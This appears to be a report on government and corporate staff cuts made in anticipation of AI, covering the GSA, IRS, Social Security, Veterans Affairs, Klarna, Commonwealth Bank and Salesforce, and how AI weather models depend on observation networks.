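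In March 2025 the available substitute was GSAi, a chatbot that about 1,500 employees of the General Services Administration (GSA) were testing. Work on it had begun under President Biden. Fortune (2025) reported that GSA had dismissed more than 1,000 people the month before, and that one employee called the chatbot "about as good as an intern". GSA also told staff not to enter non-public information. An employee who handled leases could ask for a draft letter but could not give the chatbot an internal lease file, so even a much better model could not have taken over that employee's work under those rules. GSA's acting head compared the tool to "giving a personal computer to every worker", FedScoop reported, which is a more modest claim than saying it could replace them.

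The deepest cuts came in GSA's Public Buildings Service, which runs about 8,500 owned and leased properties. Its staff fell by about 45%, from almost 5,700 in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025. Officials told GAO's auditors that they had done no workforce planning beforehand (*Federal Real Property*, 2026). They began to analyse which skills were missing only after people had left, and in December 2025 they still didn't know how many more staff they needed. The cuts accompanied a drive to get rid of federal offices, so they fit the pattern of savings made for reasons other than AI.

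The staff cuts then made it harder to get rid of the offices. About a third of the people who processed sales of government property left, and officials could no longer be sure colleagues had properly vetted the buildings on the list. One employee said the buildings service had lost nearly half its workforce "but retained 100% of the work", according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026). By then GSA had offered about 400 laid-off employees their jobs back and planned to hire another 400 people within six months. In one week of August 2026, the service told staff about 142 new vacancies.

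GSA has since made progress with AI. Its deputy head, Michael Lynch, said in June 2026 that 70% of staff regularly used AI, up from 15% when the administration took office, and that automation had freed about 400,000 hours of work. FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours* says employees had found another 500,000 hours in processes that could be improved.

These hours can be compared with the staff that GSA lost. If a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, then

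400,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 220 jobs

and the full 900,000 hours would equal 500 jobs. GSA's headcount fell by 3,045 in 2025. Automation therefore covered about 7% of the loss, and all the savings together about 16%, even if GSA saves the same hours every year and has measured them accurately. The rest of the work had to stop, slow down or pass to the remaining staff. Lynch says that the smaller workforce hasn't slowed operations, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). At least one agency that occupies GSA's buildings told auditors that services had been late.

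### The Internal Revenue Service

The earlier dates and statements suggest that the IRS cut staff for reasons other than AI. Its experience still shows how such a cut can damage whatever managers later use to replace the lost staff.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the losses in several IRS offices. The research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or as part of their jobs. The team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. A third team, under the chief technology officer, was supporting 11 AI projects in January 2025. By May it had lost half its staff and two staffing contracts had lapsed, and the IRS paused or suspended the team's support for 10 of the 11 projects.

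About 80% of the IRS's AI projects involved outside contracts, and the office that handles contracts lost over 40% of its staff. One official said the agency might never use a model it had built to rank tax returns for audit, because nobody might be left in the programme to do them. Officials also warned that fewer audits might leave too few results to train new models, especially when tax law changes, as it did in 2025.

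The IRS could not easily replace the specialists. It was under a hiring freeze, and a government-wide rule allowed one new employee for every four who left. Officials had not worked out which AI skills they needed, and their hiring plans focused on customer service and audits. GAO concluded that these gaps raised the risk that the agency's AI efforts would fail. It did not measure how much revenue or time the paused projects would have saved.

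The 2026 filing season, when most people send in their tax returns, was the first real test of the smaller IRS, because in 2025 the agency had made filing staff who accepted resignation offers stay until the season ended. According to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), an internal report in December 2025 warned that critical technology would not be ready in time and that some units would start the season short of staff or training.

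For most taxpayers, those fears proved too pessimistic. The IRS processed about 139 million individual returns by 17 April 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, with 27% fewer employees. It also implemented more than 100 tax code changes. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, judged in its *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) that the agency did better than expected in most respects. It mostly credited years of improvements to computer systems and stable leadership in the unit that ran the filing season. About 98% of returns arrived electronically, and software processed most of them without human help.

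This is good evidence that an office can run with fewer people where automation already works, but weaker evidence for cutting staff in anticipation of AI, because electronic filing and direct deposit are older technologies that the IRS had tested on real returns for years.

People who needed to speak to an employee fared worse. Staff answered 59% of calls to the main service lines and 34% of calls to the others, or about 48% overall. The line for people who cannot pay their full tax bill received 3.4 million calls; 31% of callers got through, after an average wait of 45 minutes. Staff answered 19% of calls to the line for people whose returns the IRS had held on suspicion of identity theft. These figures exclude calls handled by automated voice systems.

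The job cuts do not explain all of this. The head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service had recommended that the IRS answer fewer calls so that staff could work through letters and other cases, because phone staff had spent up to 34% of their time in early 2023 waiting for calls. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the IRS to settle their cases, but the wait was already about 19 months in 2023. Still, with more staff, the IRS would have faced less of a trade-off between phones and letters.

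The IRS filled some gaps by assigning people to the wrong jobs. In February 2026 it ordered 1,173 employees from other units to help taxpayers for 120 days, and it later extended most of those assignments. More than half held senior grades, which often go to supervisors and highly specialised technical staff, and they kept their pay while doing much lower-graded work. The agency had also invited back 1,262 people who had taken deferred resignation, and 422 returned.

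### The Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, shrank from 57,952 employees to 50,718 in 2025, a 12.5% cut. In February of that year it had announced a target of 50,000 and described its workforce as bloated. Its leaders started with a round number, as New Zealand's ministers did, so they seem to have made the cut for reasons other than expecting AI to replace staff. However, the agency also extended its use of AI on its phone lines that year.

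The agency reported that the average wait on its national phone line fell from about half an hour in January 2025 to under ten minutes by September. AI probably helped, since an automated agent that answers simple questions shortens the queue for other callers. But the agency had also moved to a new phone system in 2024, and in mid-2025 it assigned about 1,000 field office employees to the national line. Because these changes came so close together, the drop in the average wait doesn't show how much AI contributed.

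Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the reported average wait left out the time people spent waiting for the agency to call them back. A caller who hung up and got a call two hours later could be recorded as having a short wait. Moving field office staff to the phones can also lengthen queues at the counter. A fair test of the automated agent would check whether its callers settle their problem without calling again or visiting an office as often as similar callers who speak to a person.

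### Veterans Affairs

DOGE used AI to help decide which contracts to cut at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to veterans. The news organisation ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written a tool to mark contracts as "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation.

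The engineer said that people were supposed to check the results, so a mark alone did not end a contract. But the errors show that using AI to do work differs from using it to judge whether work matters. A contract's opening pages may contain the parties and legal terms but no indication that a hospital depends on the service.

The department also based its job cuts on a headcount target. In early 2025 it planned to return to its 2019 level of just under 400,000 employees, which would have removed about 80,000 people. It dropped that plan in July and relied on attrition and voluntary departures. Its staff fell by about 29,000, or 6%, during the year, and it hired 28,842 new employees by January 2026. More than 10,000 nurses left the federal government in that period and more than 6,000 joined. The department made these cuts for reasons other than AI.

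While the department as a whole was shrinking, it completed a record number of disability and pension claims. By its own figures, it completed about 3 million in fiscal 2025, up from about 2.5 million the year before. Richelle Gibson, one of its deputy directors, said that automation now lets it "make decisions on simple things within hours", according to FedScoop.

However, output had already risen by about a quarter in fiscal 2024, before the cuts began, from about 2 million claims the previous year. The department had hired thousands of claims staff after a 2022 law extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, and it had started automating the collection of evidence in 2021. New employees take time to learn the work, so some of the gains in 2025 probably came from people hired earlier. AI may well have sped up the simple claims. To find out by how much, the department could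 compare medical conditions where it uses automation with similar ones where it doesn't, and check how often veterans win appeals in each group.

### Whether the cuts slowed the adoption of AI

*How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the cuts worked against the government's own plans for AI, mainly because agencies lost the people who could install and manage AI systems and the employees who remained came to see AI as a threat to their jobs.

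The first reason rests partly on timing. President Biden's October 2023 order had started a drive to hire AI specialists, and about a quarter of the federal job advertisements that mentioned AI skills dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people who got those jobs were still on probation in February 2025, so they were among the easiest to dismiss. GSA also closed 18F, a small team that built digital services for other agencies. The IRS audit is good evidence for this part of the argument because it lists the teams that lost staff and the projects that stopped.

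The second reason is harder to test. Brookings suggests that worried employees may have been slow to cooperate or quietly blocked pilots, and anyone who did so had good reason to hide it. *Federal workforce trauma is creating a stumbling block for AI adoption*, a commentary in Government Executive, cites a survey of 11,083 federal employees that found sharp falls in morale, and adds that disengaged workers tend to resist AI. But the survey didn't measure AI use. At GSA, which had lost almost a quarter of its staff, regular use of AI rose more than fourfold in about 18 months.

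GSA's figures don't refute Brookings, though, because an employee can use a chatbot every day to tidy up emails while keeping quiet about a task that software could take over completely. Fear of dismissal would do the most harm to adoption that depends on employees explaining how their own work could be automated. GSA's employees reported 500,000 hours of possible savings, which suggests that many of them were willing to do so, at least once the agency was hiring again.

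Defenders of the cuts can argue that the government did largely the same work with a tenth fewer people. Tax refunds still arrived, and veterans' claims were processed faster. Columbia Gorge News reported that Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, estimated that the reductions save about $41 billion a year, or just over 2% of the federal deficit. Some of the most pessimistic predictions were wrong, and the government would have saved less if it had waited until every warning was resolved.

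The estimate covers what the government no longer pays its former staff. Those savings would have to be weighed against any tax the IRS fails to collect, the cost of rehiring and the time callers spend on hold. These effects take longer to appear than the savings. When the IRS skips an audit, for example, it can lose tax that nobody knew was owed.

In January 2026, Brookings recommended that agencies present AI as a way to improve services rather than reduce staff. Three months later, Lynch described GSA's automation drive in similar terms, promising to "not replace people" but to move them to more valuable work. Lynch said the drive would also help with "some of the workforce challenges we've had".

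## How companies cut staff on the expectation of AI

Many company executives say they have cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work, whereas most of the US government's 2025 job cuts had little to do with expectations of AI. The best-known evidence about companies comes from *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026), which surveyed 1,006 senior executives in December 2025.

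### The executive survey

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who co-founded the Return on AI Institute, surveyed executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made low to moderate cuts in headcount, 21% had made large cuts, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use, according to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*.

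The institute's report concluded that cuts in anticipation of AI were "thirty times" as common as cuts after implementation, according to HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. That ratio compares the 60% who made cuts of any size in anticipation with the 2% who made large cuts after implementation. Counting only large cuts in both groups, the ratio is 21 to 2, or about ten to one. The report also describes the cuts as "actual or planned", so some may not have happened yet.

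The survey relies on what executives said about their own companies. It counts executives rather than jobs, so a company that removed three posts could count as much as one that removed three thousand. The institute has an interest in the findings because its partner, Scaled Agile, sells management training, and the report advises companies to train their leaders and staff.

Still, the executives had little reason to understate what AI was already doing, because saying that AI had taken over the work would have sounded better than saying they hoped it would. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that anticipatory cuts are common, but it can't show how many jobs the cuts eliminated.

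### What other surveys found

Other surveys give very different totals. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 14% of people at organisations that use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. In the previous year's survey, 32% had expected such a decline (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). In October 2025, bankers at Goldman Sachs put the share of companies cutting jobs because of AI at 11% overall and 31% in technology, media and communications (Fortune, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*, 2025).

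The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in its region every August. In 2026, 4% of the service firms that used AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, and no manufacturers had. More than a third of the service firms using AI had retrained staff, according to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). By contrast, the advisory firm Gartner found that 80% of large companies that had tried out AI or similar automation had reduced their workforce, Angelo reported in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (2026).

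| Source | Who answered | Share reporting cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Angelo, on Gartner | 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | 80% of those that had piloted AI or autonomous technology |
| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 senior executives | 60%, in anticipation of AI |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,521 people at organisations that use AI | 14%, where AI contributed to a smaller total workforce |
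| Fortune, on Goldman Sachs | Bankers, about their clients | 11%, because of AI |
| New York Fed | Firms in New York and northern New Jersey | 4% of service firms that use AI, within six months |

Differences between the questions explain part of this range. Gartner counted companies that shrank after a pilot, which doesn't establish that AI was the reason. McKinsey counted only organisations whose total workforce fell, so a company that dismissed 50 clerks and hired 60 engineers would not be counted. The New York Fed asked about the effects of adopting AI, so its survey would miss a company that cut staff before adopting it.

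McKinsey's results still suggest that the 60% figure overstates how readily companies act on their expectations. Although 32% of companies expected AI to reduce their staff, less than half that share reported a decline. Many of the others probably waited, or found that they still needed the people. Even so, the share expecting a decline over the next year has risen to 39%.

### When AI is only a label

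US employers blamed AI for 101,743 job cuts in the first half of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tracks the reasons employers publicly give for job cuts. AI has become the most common stated reason, ahead of poor economic conditions.

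These announced cuts, about 17,000 a month, are still small for the US economy, where employers laid off or dismissed about 1.6 million people in September 2026. New claims for unemployment benefit were at a record low in November, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Some companies also use AI as an excuse for layoffs that have other causes. The research firm Forrester calls this "AI-washing", but it also uses the term for layoffs made in premature anticipation of AI, according to Fortune's *AI washing and forever layoffs* (2026). A better forecast could prevent only the premature layoffs. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspected that some companies "dress up layoffs as a good news story", Fortune (2026) reported.

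Layoff notices give some support to that suspicion. US employers must file a notice before a mass layoff, and New York's form has a box for naming automation as a cause. None of 162 companies, whose notices covered 28,300 workers, used it, according to SoftwareSeni's *Six Data Points That Prove AI Is Not Behind the 2025 Layoff*. Amazon gave "economic" reasons for cutting 660 New York jobs, although its chief executive had talked publicly about AI's effect on the workforce. But a company that cuts staff early could honestly leave the box empty because automation has not yet replaced anyone, so the notices are better evidence against actual replacement than against cuts made in anticipation of it.

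In other cases AI is the real cause of a cut, but only because it costs so much. Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash while they spent heavily on AI infrastructure. The software company GitLab cut 14% of its staff in June 2026 to pay for rebuilding its systems for AI agents, according to Forkast. A company that cuts staff for this reason may have no particular plan for AI to do their work.

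Wider employment data don't show large-scale replacement either. In October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is strong evidence that AI has not already replaced workers across the economy. It is weaker evidence about cuts made in anticipation of AI, because a company that dismisses people before it uses AI weakens the link the researchers looked for.

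The workforce data company Revelio Labs tries to separate the two by tracking both how exposed each occupation is to AI and which firms have adopted it. Its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that job postings in the most exposed occupations lagged 29% behind those in the least exposed in September 2026. The gap was 40% in July, so it changes too fast to measure AI's lasting effect. High interest rates or a slump in technology hiring could also widen it, because the most exposed occupations often depend on both.

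Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has a different weakness. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson pointed out that adopters may take customers from the other firms. Employment could then rise at the adopters even as occupations exposed to AI shrink overall, according to Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026).

Revelio's chief economist, Lisa Simon, doubts that the big layoff announcements are credible but thinks AI is enabling much of the fall in hiring. "Companies have got away with not hiring at the usual rate", she told The Irish Times in *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026). Her view is consistent with the 29% of executives who were hiring less in anticipation of AI. The New York Fed also found that 15% of service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, although 13% of those firms had hired more people to help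 them use it. A hiring freeze draws less attention than a layoff and is easier to reverse, but it mostly affects people at the start of their careers.

### Why managers cut early

A manager who has spent a lot on AI needs to show a return. If AI makes employees more efficient, the company should need fewer of them, so dismissing some is a quick way to produce the promised saving. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes this pressure at US public companies and reports that some cut jobs before investing in AI, to free up the money. In a survey of 604 chief executives by the consultancy BCG, half believed that keeping their own jobs depended on getting AI right by 2026.

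Managers may also hope that investors will reward the announcement. Shares in Block, a payments company, jumped when it said it would reduce its staff because of AI. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had told shareholders that a much smaller team could do more with the company's AI tools, according to Cheapism's *Is AI taking over jobs*. Block was unusual, since Ma and colleagues found that the average effect of such announcements on share prices was close to zero. A few large gains could still tempt other managers.

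The savings in wages are more dependable. Once the company has paid severance, they show up in its accounts within months. The losses usually take longer and appear in another department's figures. Suppose a company has 100 customer service agents, each costing $60,000 a year, and dismisses 30 of them:

30 × $60,000 = $1.8 million saved a year

The company has 600,000 customers, each worth $100 a year in profit. If worse service drives away 3% of them, it loses

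600,000 × 0.03 × $100 = $1.8 million a year

and the saving has gone. But the customers may not leave until their contracts expire, and the sales department may blame a rival's lower price. The manager who made the cut can report the full saving in the meantime and may have changed jobs by the time anyone connects the two.

Companies also copy each other. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, 99% of chief executives expect AI and automation to bring at least some job cuts within two years. A chief executive who keeps staff while competitors cut has to explain the higher costs every quarter. If the cuts turn out to be a mistake, boards forgive it more easily when the whole industry made it too.

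Some chief executives link layoffs to AI partly to frighten the remaining staff into using it. New Zealand's ministers used similar but milder reasoning when they said that agencies would not adopt AI without pressure.

Managers also have reasons to keep people they no longer need. The political writer Richard Hanania lists eight, including having "people to boss around" and someone to share the blame when things go wrong. If Hanania is right, companies will often be slow to cut jobs even after AI can do them, and a chief executive who sets a target for job cuts may be correcting for that. The low rate of US layoffs is equally consistent with this view and with AI not yet being able to do the jobs.

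### What happened to productivity and returns

Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied how AI layoffs affect the employees who stay. They analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, along with thousands of company financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and the harshest were about job security. When a company announced layoffs because of AI, its employees' attitude to AI worsened sharply.

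Companies whose employees were more positive about AI were also more productive. Managers' tone when discussing AI in about 10,000 earnings calls had no significant relationship with productivity. Ma concludes that AI layoffs are self-defeating, because frightened employees resist the technology meant to make them efficient.

The evidence that morale fell after an announcement is convincing. It is less certain that the layoffs lowered productivity, because a company in trouble may have low productivity, unhappy employees and layoffs all at once. Good AI tools could also improve both attitudes and output. Showing that the layoffs were responsible would require comparing companies that cut jobs with similar ones that didn't, from before the announcement until well after it. Brookings made much the same argument about federal employees.

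Gartner found that companies reporting high financial returns on their AI and automation projects had cut jobs at almost the same rate as companies reporting low or negative returns. Most cuts were modest, averaging between 1% and 15% of staff, according to CIO (2026). The companies with the best results used AI mainly to make their employees more productive.

Many commentators took this to mean that the layoffs had failed. The Daily Reporter (2026), for example, reported a Gartner analyst's point that cuts create room in the budget but no return. The result can also be read as evidence that early cuts don't usually do serious damage, because companies that made them didn't report worse returns. But four in five companies had cut staff, so Gartner had few others to compare them with. Gartner also sells advice on how to manage AI, so it benefits if executives conclude that success takes more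 than dismissing people.

Measures of success are vague throughout this debate. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 90% of organisations said they got at least moderate value from AI. In a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their company. Both could be true if "value" includes better presentations and happier customers. McKinsey found a similar gap, with 80% of respondents saying AI made them more productive but only 37% saying it had raised their organisation's operating profit.

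### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, became the best-known example of AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its new AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Klarna, customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11 and came back with the same problem 25% less often. They were also as satisfied as with human agents, the company said. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

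Klarna had also stopped hiring, and its own workforce shrank by 40%, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, starting with a small pilot for remote workers.

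Klarna kept using its AI assistant after the change of course, which press accounts often present as the end of its attempt to replace people with AI. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change. Klarna still expects to reduce its staff by another third by 2030, but it has given up the idea that it could run customer service with very few people.

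Klarna's first figures were better than many companies collect, since they covered real customers and counted repeat enquiries, but they were averages from a single month. If an assistant deals quickly with a million questions about payment dates and badly with ten thousand disputed purchases, the average will hardly change, but the customers with disputed purchases may never come back. Klarna could have checked for this by comparing the difficult cases separately and tracking how many of those customers stayed.

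### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller mistake and corrected it faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

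Bloomberg reported that the bank reversed the decision on 21 August and apologised. The bank admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant. The affected employees could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

Even the bank's own number should have raised doubts. Spread over 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is

2,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 44 calls each

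or about nine a working day, which is very few for a call-centre employee unless the calls are unusually long. If an employee normally takes 40 calls a day, the bot had saved the work of about ten people, not 45. The bank had a substitute in operation but had not shown that it could do the work of the people it planned to dismiss. A few weeks of parallel running, with a count of all calls and not only those the bot took, would have revealed the problem before the announcement.

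The dispute also shows that it helps when someone outside management can check the claim. Employees knew that the phones were busier, and the union could challenge the bank before a tribunal. A company without a union could have made the same error and used overtime to fill the gap for much longer.

### Cuts that lasted

Salesforce, a business software company, is the strongest candidate for an early cut that worked. It stopped replacing support engineers who left and reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, crediting its AI product Agentforce. A cut that large would be hard to sustain unless the software could handle a large share of customers' questions.

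Still, the headcount doesn't show whether customers now wait longer or have to ask twice. Salesforce also sells Agentforce to other companies, so its layoffs serve as advertising for the product. Salesforce was already using Agentforce while it reduced its staff, so it may have made some of the cuts after the AI had been shown to work.

In a survey by Careerminds, a company that helps dismissed workers find jobs, 35.6% of employers had rehired for more than half of the posts they cut, and nearly a third had rehired for between a quarter and a half. That leaves roughly a third who had refilled fewer than a quarter. Most of these employers had therefore misjudged a substantial share of their cuts. Those who refilled the fewest posts appear to have been largely right, or at least willing to accept the results, though some may have been unable to afford to rehire.

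Companies that cut staff early are now more likely to manage without them because AI has improved. The models behind Klarna's first assistant were far weaker than those behind the AI agents of late 2026. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said that their organisation had decided against buying software because AI coding agents could help build it in-house. A company that cut programmers too soon in 2024 might therefore do well with the smaller team now. But its managers would still have to count the problems it had in the meantime, and compare it with a rival that waited until 2026 to make the same cut with better tools.

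### When a company can afford the mistake

Companies can usually recover from such mistakes more easily than governments. Klarna's customers could use another payment service, and the Commonwealth Bank's could move their accounts, but a taxpayer who can't get through to the IRS has no other tax office to call. The threat of losing customers gives a company's managers a reason to notice and fix poor service. If they don't, a competitor can do the work, and most of the loss falls on the shareholders.

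Companies can also reverse a decision without new legislation or a budget vote. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs in about a month. Denmark shut down its failed debt collection system in 2015 and, more than ten years later, was still waiting for the replacement to take on some business tax debts. This is partly because 45 jobs are easier to restore than a national collection service. Governments can undo small cuts quickly too, as GSA did when it offered about 400 employees their jobs back.

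A company loses this advantage when its customers can't leave. If a water company dismisses the engineers who know where its old pipes run, households can't switch to another network when repairs slow down. A hospital that depends on one supplier for its patient records has the same problem. A company with captive customers resembles a public agency, except that voters can't remove its managers.

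Poor work can also harm people who never chose to deal with the company. A chemical plant that replaces experienced safety inspectors with an unproven AI system saves money every year until there is an accident, and then the neighbours suffer much of the harm. Since serious accidents are rare, several years without one are weak evidence that the system works. Managers would get little warning from customers or the share price.

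The most serious exception is when many companies make the same mistake together. A bank that cuts too many fraud investigators can hire some from its competitors. But if banks have all copied each other's cuts, the experienced investigators may have retired or moved to other work, and nobody will have trained new ones. Pay already shows some signs of competition for the staff who remain. In August 2026, hourly earnings in the US information sector were 5.2% higher than a year earlier, compared with 3.1% across the economy, according to HRD's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). So although copying a competitor's cut is safer for a manager's reputation, it makes the cut more expensive for the company to undo.

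## What happens when data collection is cut and AI is meant to fill the gap

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank could undo their cuts because customers kept calling and employees could answer them. A missed measurement is harder to recover, because if nobody measures the air above Kansas this morning, nobody can go back and do it next year.

Weather forecasting is the most useful case for studying cuts to data collection because AI already works there. AI models now predict hurricane paths better than US government forecasters do, so the main uncertainty is how much data the models still need to forecast well.

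### How an AI model forecasts the weather

Conventional weather models solve the equations of physics. To start, they need an estimate of the temperature, wind and moisture everywhere, including places where nobody takes measurements. Forecasting centres make this estimate, called an analysis, by combining new observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. They have also used the same procedure to reconstruct the weather of past decades. The best-known reconstruction, or reanalysis, is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

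Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis. The model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state some hours later, often six. The training software compares the prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can forecast without solving any physics equations. Each day it starts from the latest analysis and predicts six hours ahead, then uses its own prediction as the starting point for the next six, taking forty steps to produce a ten-day forecast.

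The model therefore needs observations twice, first for its training record and then for each day's starting point. Almost all AI weather models still take that starting point from a conventional analysis, according to Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*. They describe how an error at the start grows:

error after *t* days ≈ starting error × e^(*gt*)

Here *g* is the rate of growth. In the atmosphere, errors roughly double each day, so a starting error twice as large costs about a day of useful forecast. More generally,

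days lost ≈ log₂(new starting error ÷ old starting error)

A starting error that is 50% larger shortens the useful length of a weather forecast by about 14 hours. A better AI model can slow the growth of errors a little, but because the weather is chaotic, even a perfect model would make less accurate forecasts if its starting data were poor.

Some newer systems work directly from raw observations. HealDA, which Gupta and colleagues built, uses AI to produce the analysis itself. It takes under a second on one graphics processor, while ECMWF needs about an hour on roughly 1,800 computer nodes to produce the analyses for its main set of forecasts. Forecasts that start from HealDA are still up to a day behind ECMWF's, but a government could reasonably expect such systems to save it a lot of computing. It would still have to pay for the observing network, because HealDA uses about 10 million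 measurements for each analysis.

### The record on hurricanes

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model has made the most accurate hurricane track forecasts of 2026 so far. It beat every other publicly available model and the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. This is the second season in a row in which the model has come out ahead.

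When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in early October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin. Two seasons of results are hard to attribute to luck, though one correct forecast is weak evidence because some model will be right about any storm.

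The speed of this change supports the case for planning for AI early. New forecasting models usually take years to refine. The Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, and by the end of that season the model was among the best at predicting the path and strength of storms. An agency that assumed in 2023 that AI would need another decade, and planned accordingly, would have been badly wrong.

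However, AI models differed in how well they predicted Isaias (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*), so an agency can't assume that the one it buys will match the best. AI's success was also limited to calculating the forecast. DeepMind's earlier models GraphCast and GenCast both needed a good conventional analysis to start from, and no model has been shown to forecast a hurricane without measurements of the atmosphere around it.

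### What happens when researchers remove observations

Researchers can test how much a model depends on a kind of observation by withholding it and comparing the forecasts. The most reassuring result comes from ObsCast, a Microsoft system that learns only from observations and forecasts up to 18 hours ahead. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) withheld data from a random 30% of US ground stations, and then from a random 50%, but kept the satellite, radar and balloon data.

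With 30% of the stations gone, the errors in temperature, wind and humidity were almost the same as before. With half of them gone, the errors rose modestly, and ObsCast still did better than the US government's main short-range model. This is probably because the observations overlap, so if one station fails, the model can use its neighbours and the satellite image of the clouds above it.

In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a global weather system from Shanghai by running it for a year with one satellite instrument removed at a time. This generally made the analysis worse, but removing three kinds of satellite data did little harm at first, and some errors even fell. Those data had often been missing from the training record. When the researchers filled the gaps with simulated observations and retrained the model, removing the same data did much more harm.

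In the first test, the model did not have enough data to learn how to use these instruments, so an official who saw only that test might have concluded that the instruments were a waste of money. The second test probably overstates their value, because simulated observations are cleaner than real ones. Xu and colleagues warn against judging an observation's importance from such tests alone.

Gupta and colleagues removed a class of processed satellite data, including wind estimates, from HealDA. Without retraining, errors in the analysis rose by 10–20% for most variables. After some retraining, the errors were only 3–6% higher than in the original, and forecasts lost about 3 to 6 hours of lead time, so a forecast for Friday evening would be about as good as the old forecast for late Friday night.

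That may sound trivial, but Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour improvement with a decade of conventional model development. At that rate, 3 to 6 hours is worth

3 ÷ 2.4 to 6 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1.3 to 2.5 years of progress

The test doesn't measure the value of the satellites precisely, because some of the data the researchers removed were values from a conventional weather model that had been mixed in with the measurements.

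| System | What researchers removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ObsCast | 30% of ground stations, at random | Almost none |
| ObsCast | 50% of ground stations, at random | Modestly larger errors |
| FuXiWeather2 | One satellite instrument at a time | Usually larger errors, but the size depended on gaps in the training record |
| HealDA | Processed satellite data, with retraining | 3–6% larger errors in the analysis, 3 to 6 hours of lead time lost |

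### Why a real cut could do more harm

The ObsCast test resembles a day when many of the network's stations fail to report. Budget cuts usually aren't random in this way. A government might close every station in a remote region, or stop launching balloons across several states. When stations are lost at random, most still have a working neighbour, but a regional closure can leave hundreds of kilometres without a working station.

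At longer lead times, ObsCast did substantially worse than the government's model along the northern edge of the United States. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of continuous information about weather arriving from Canada. Missing observations upwind can hurt forecasts even when a network has plenty of stations on average.

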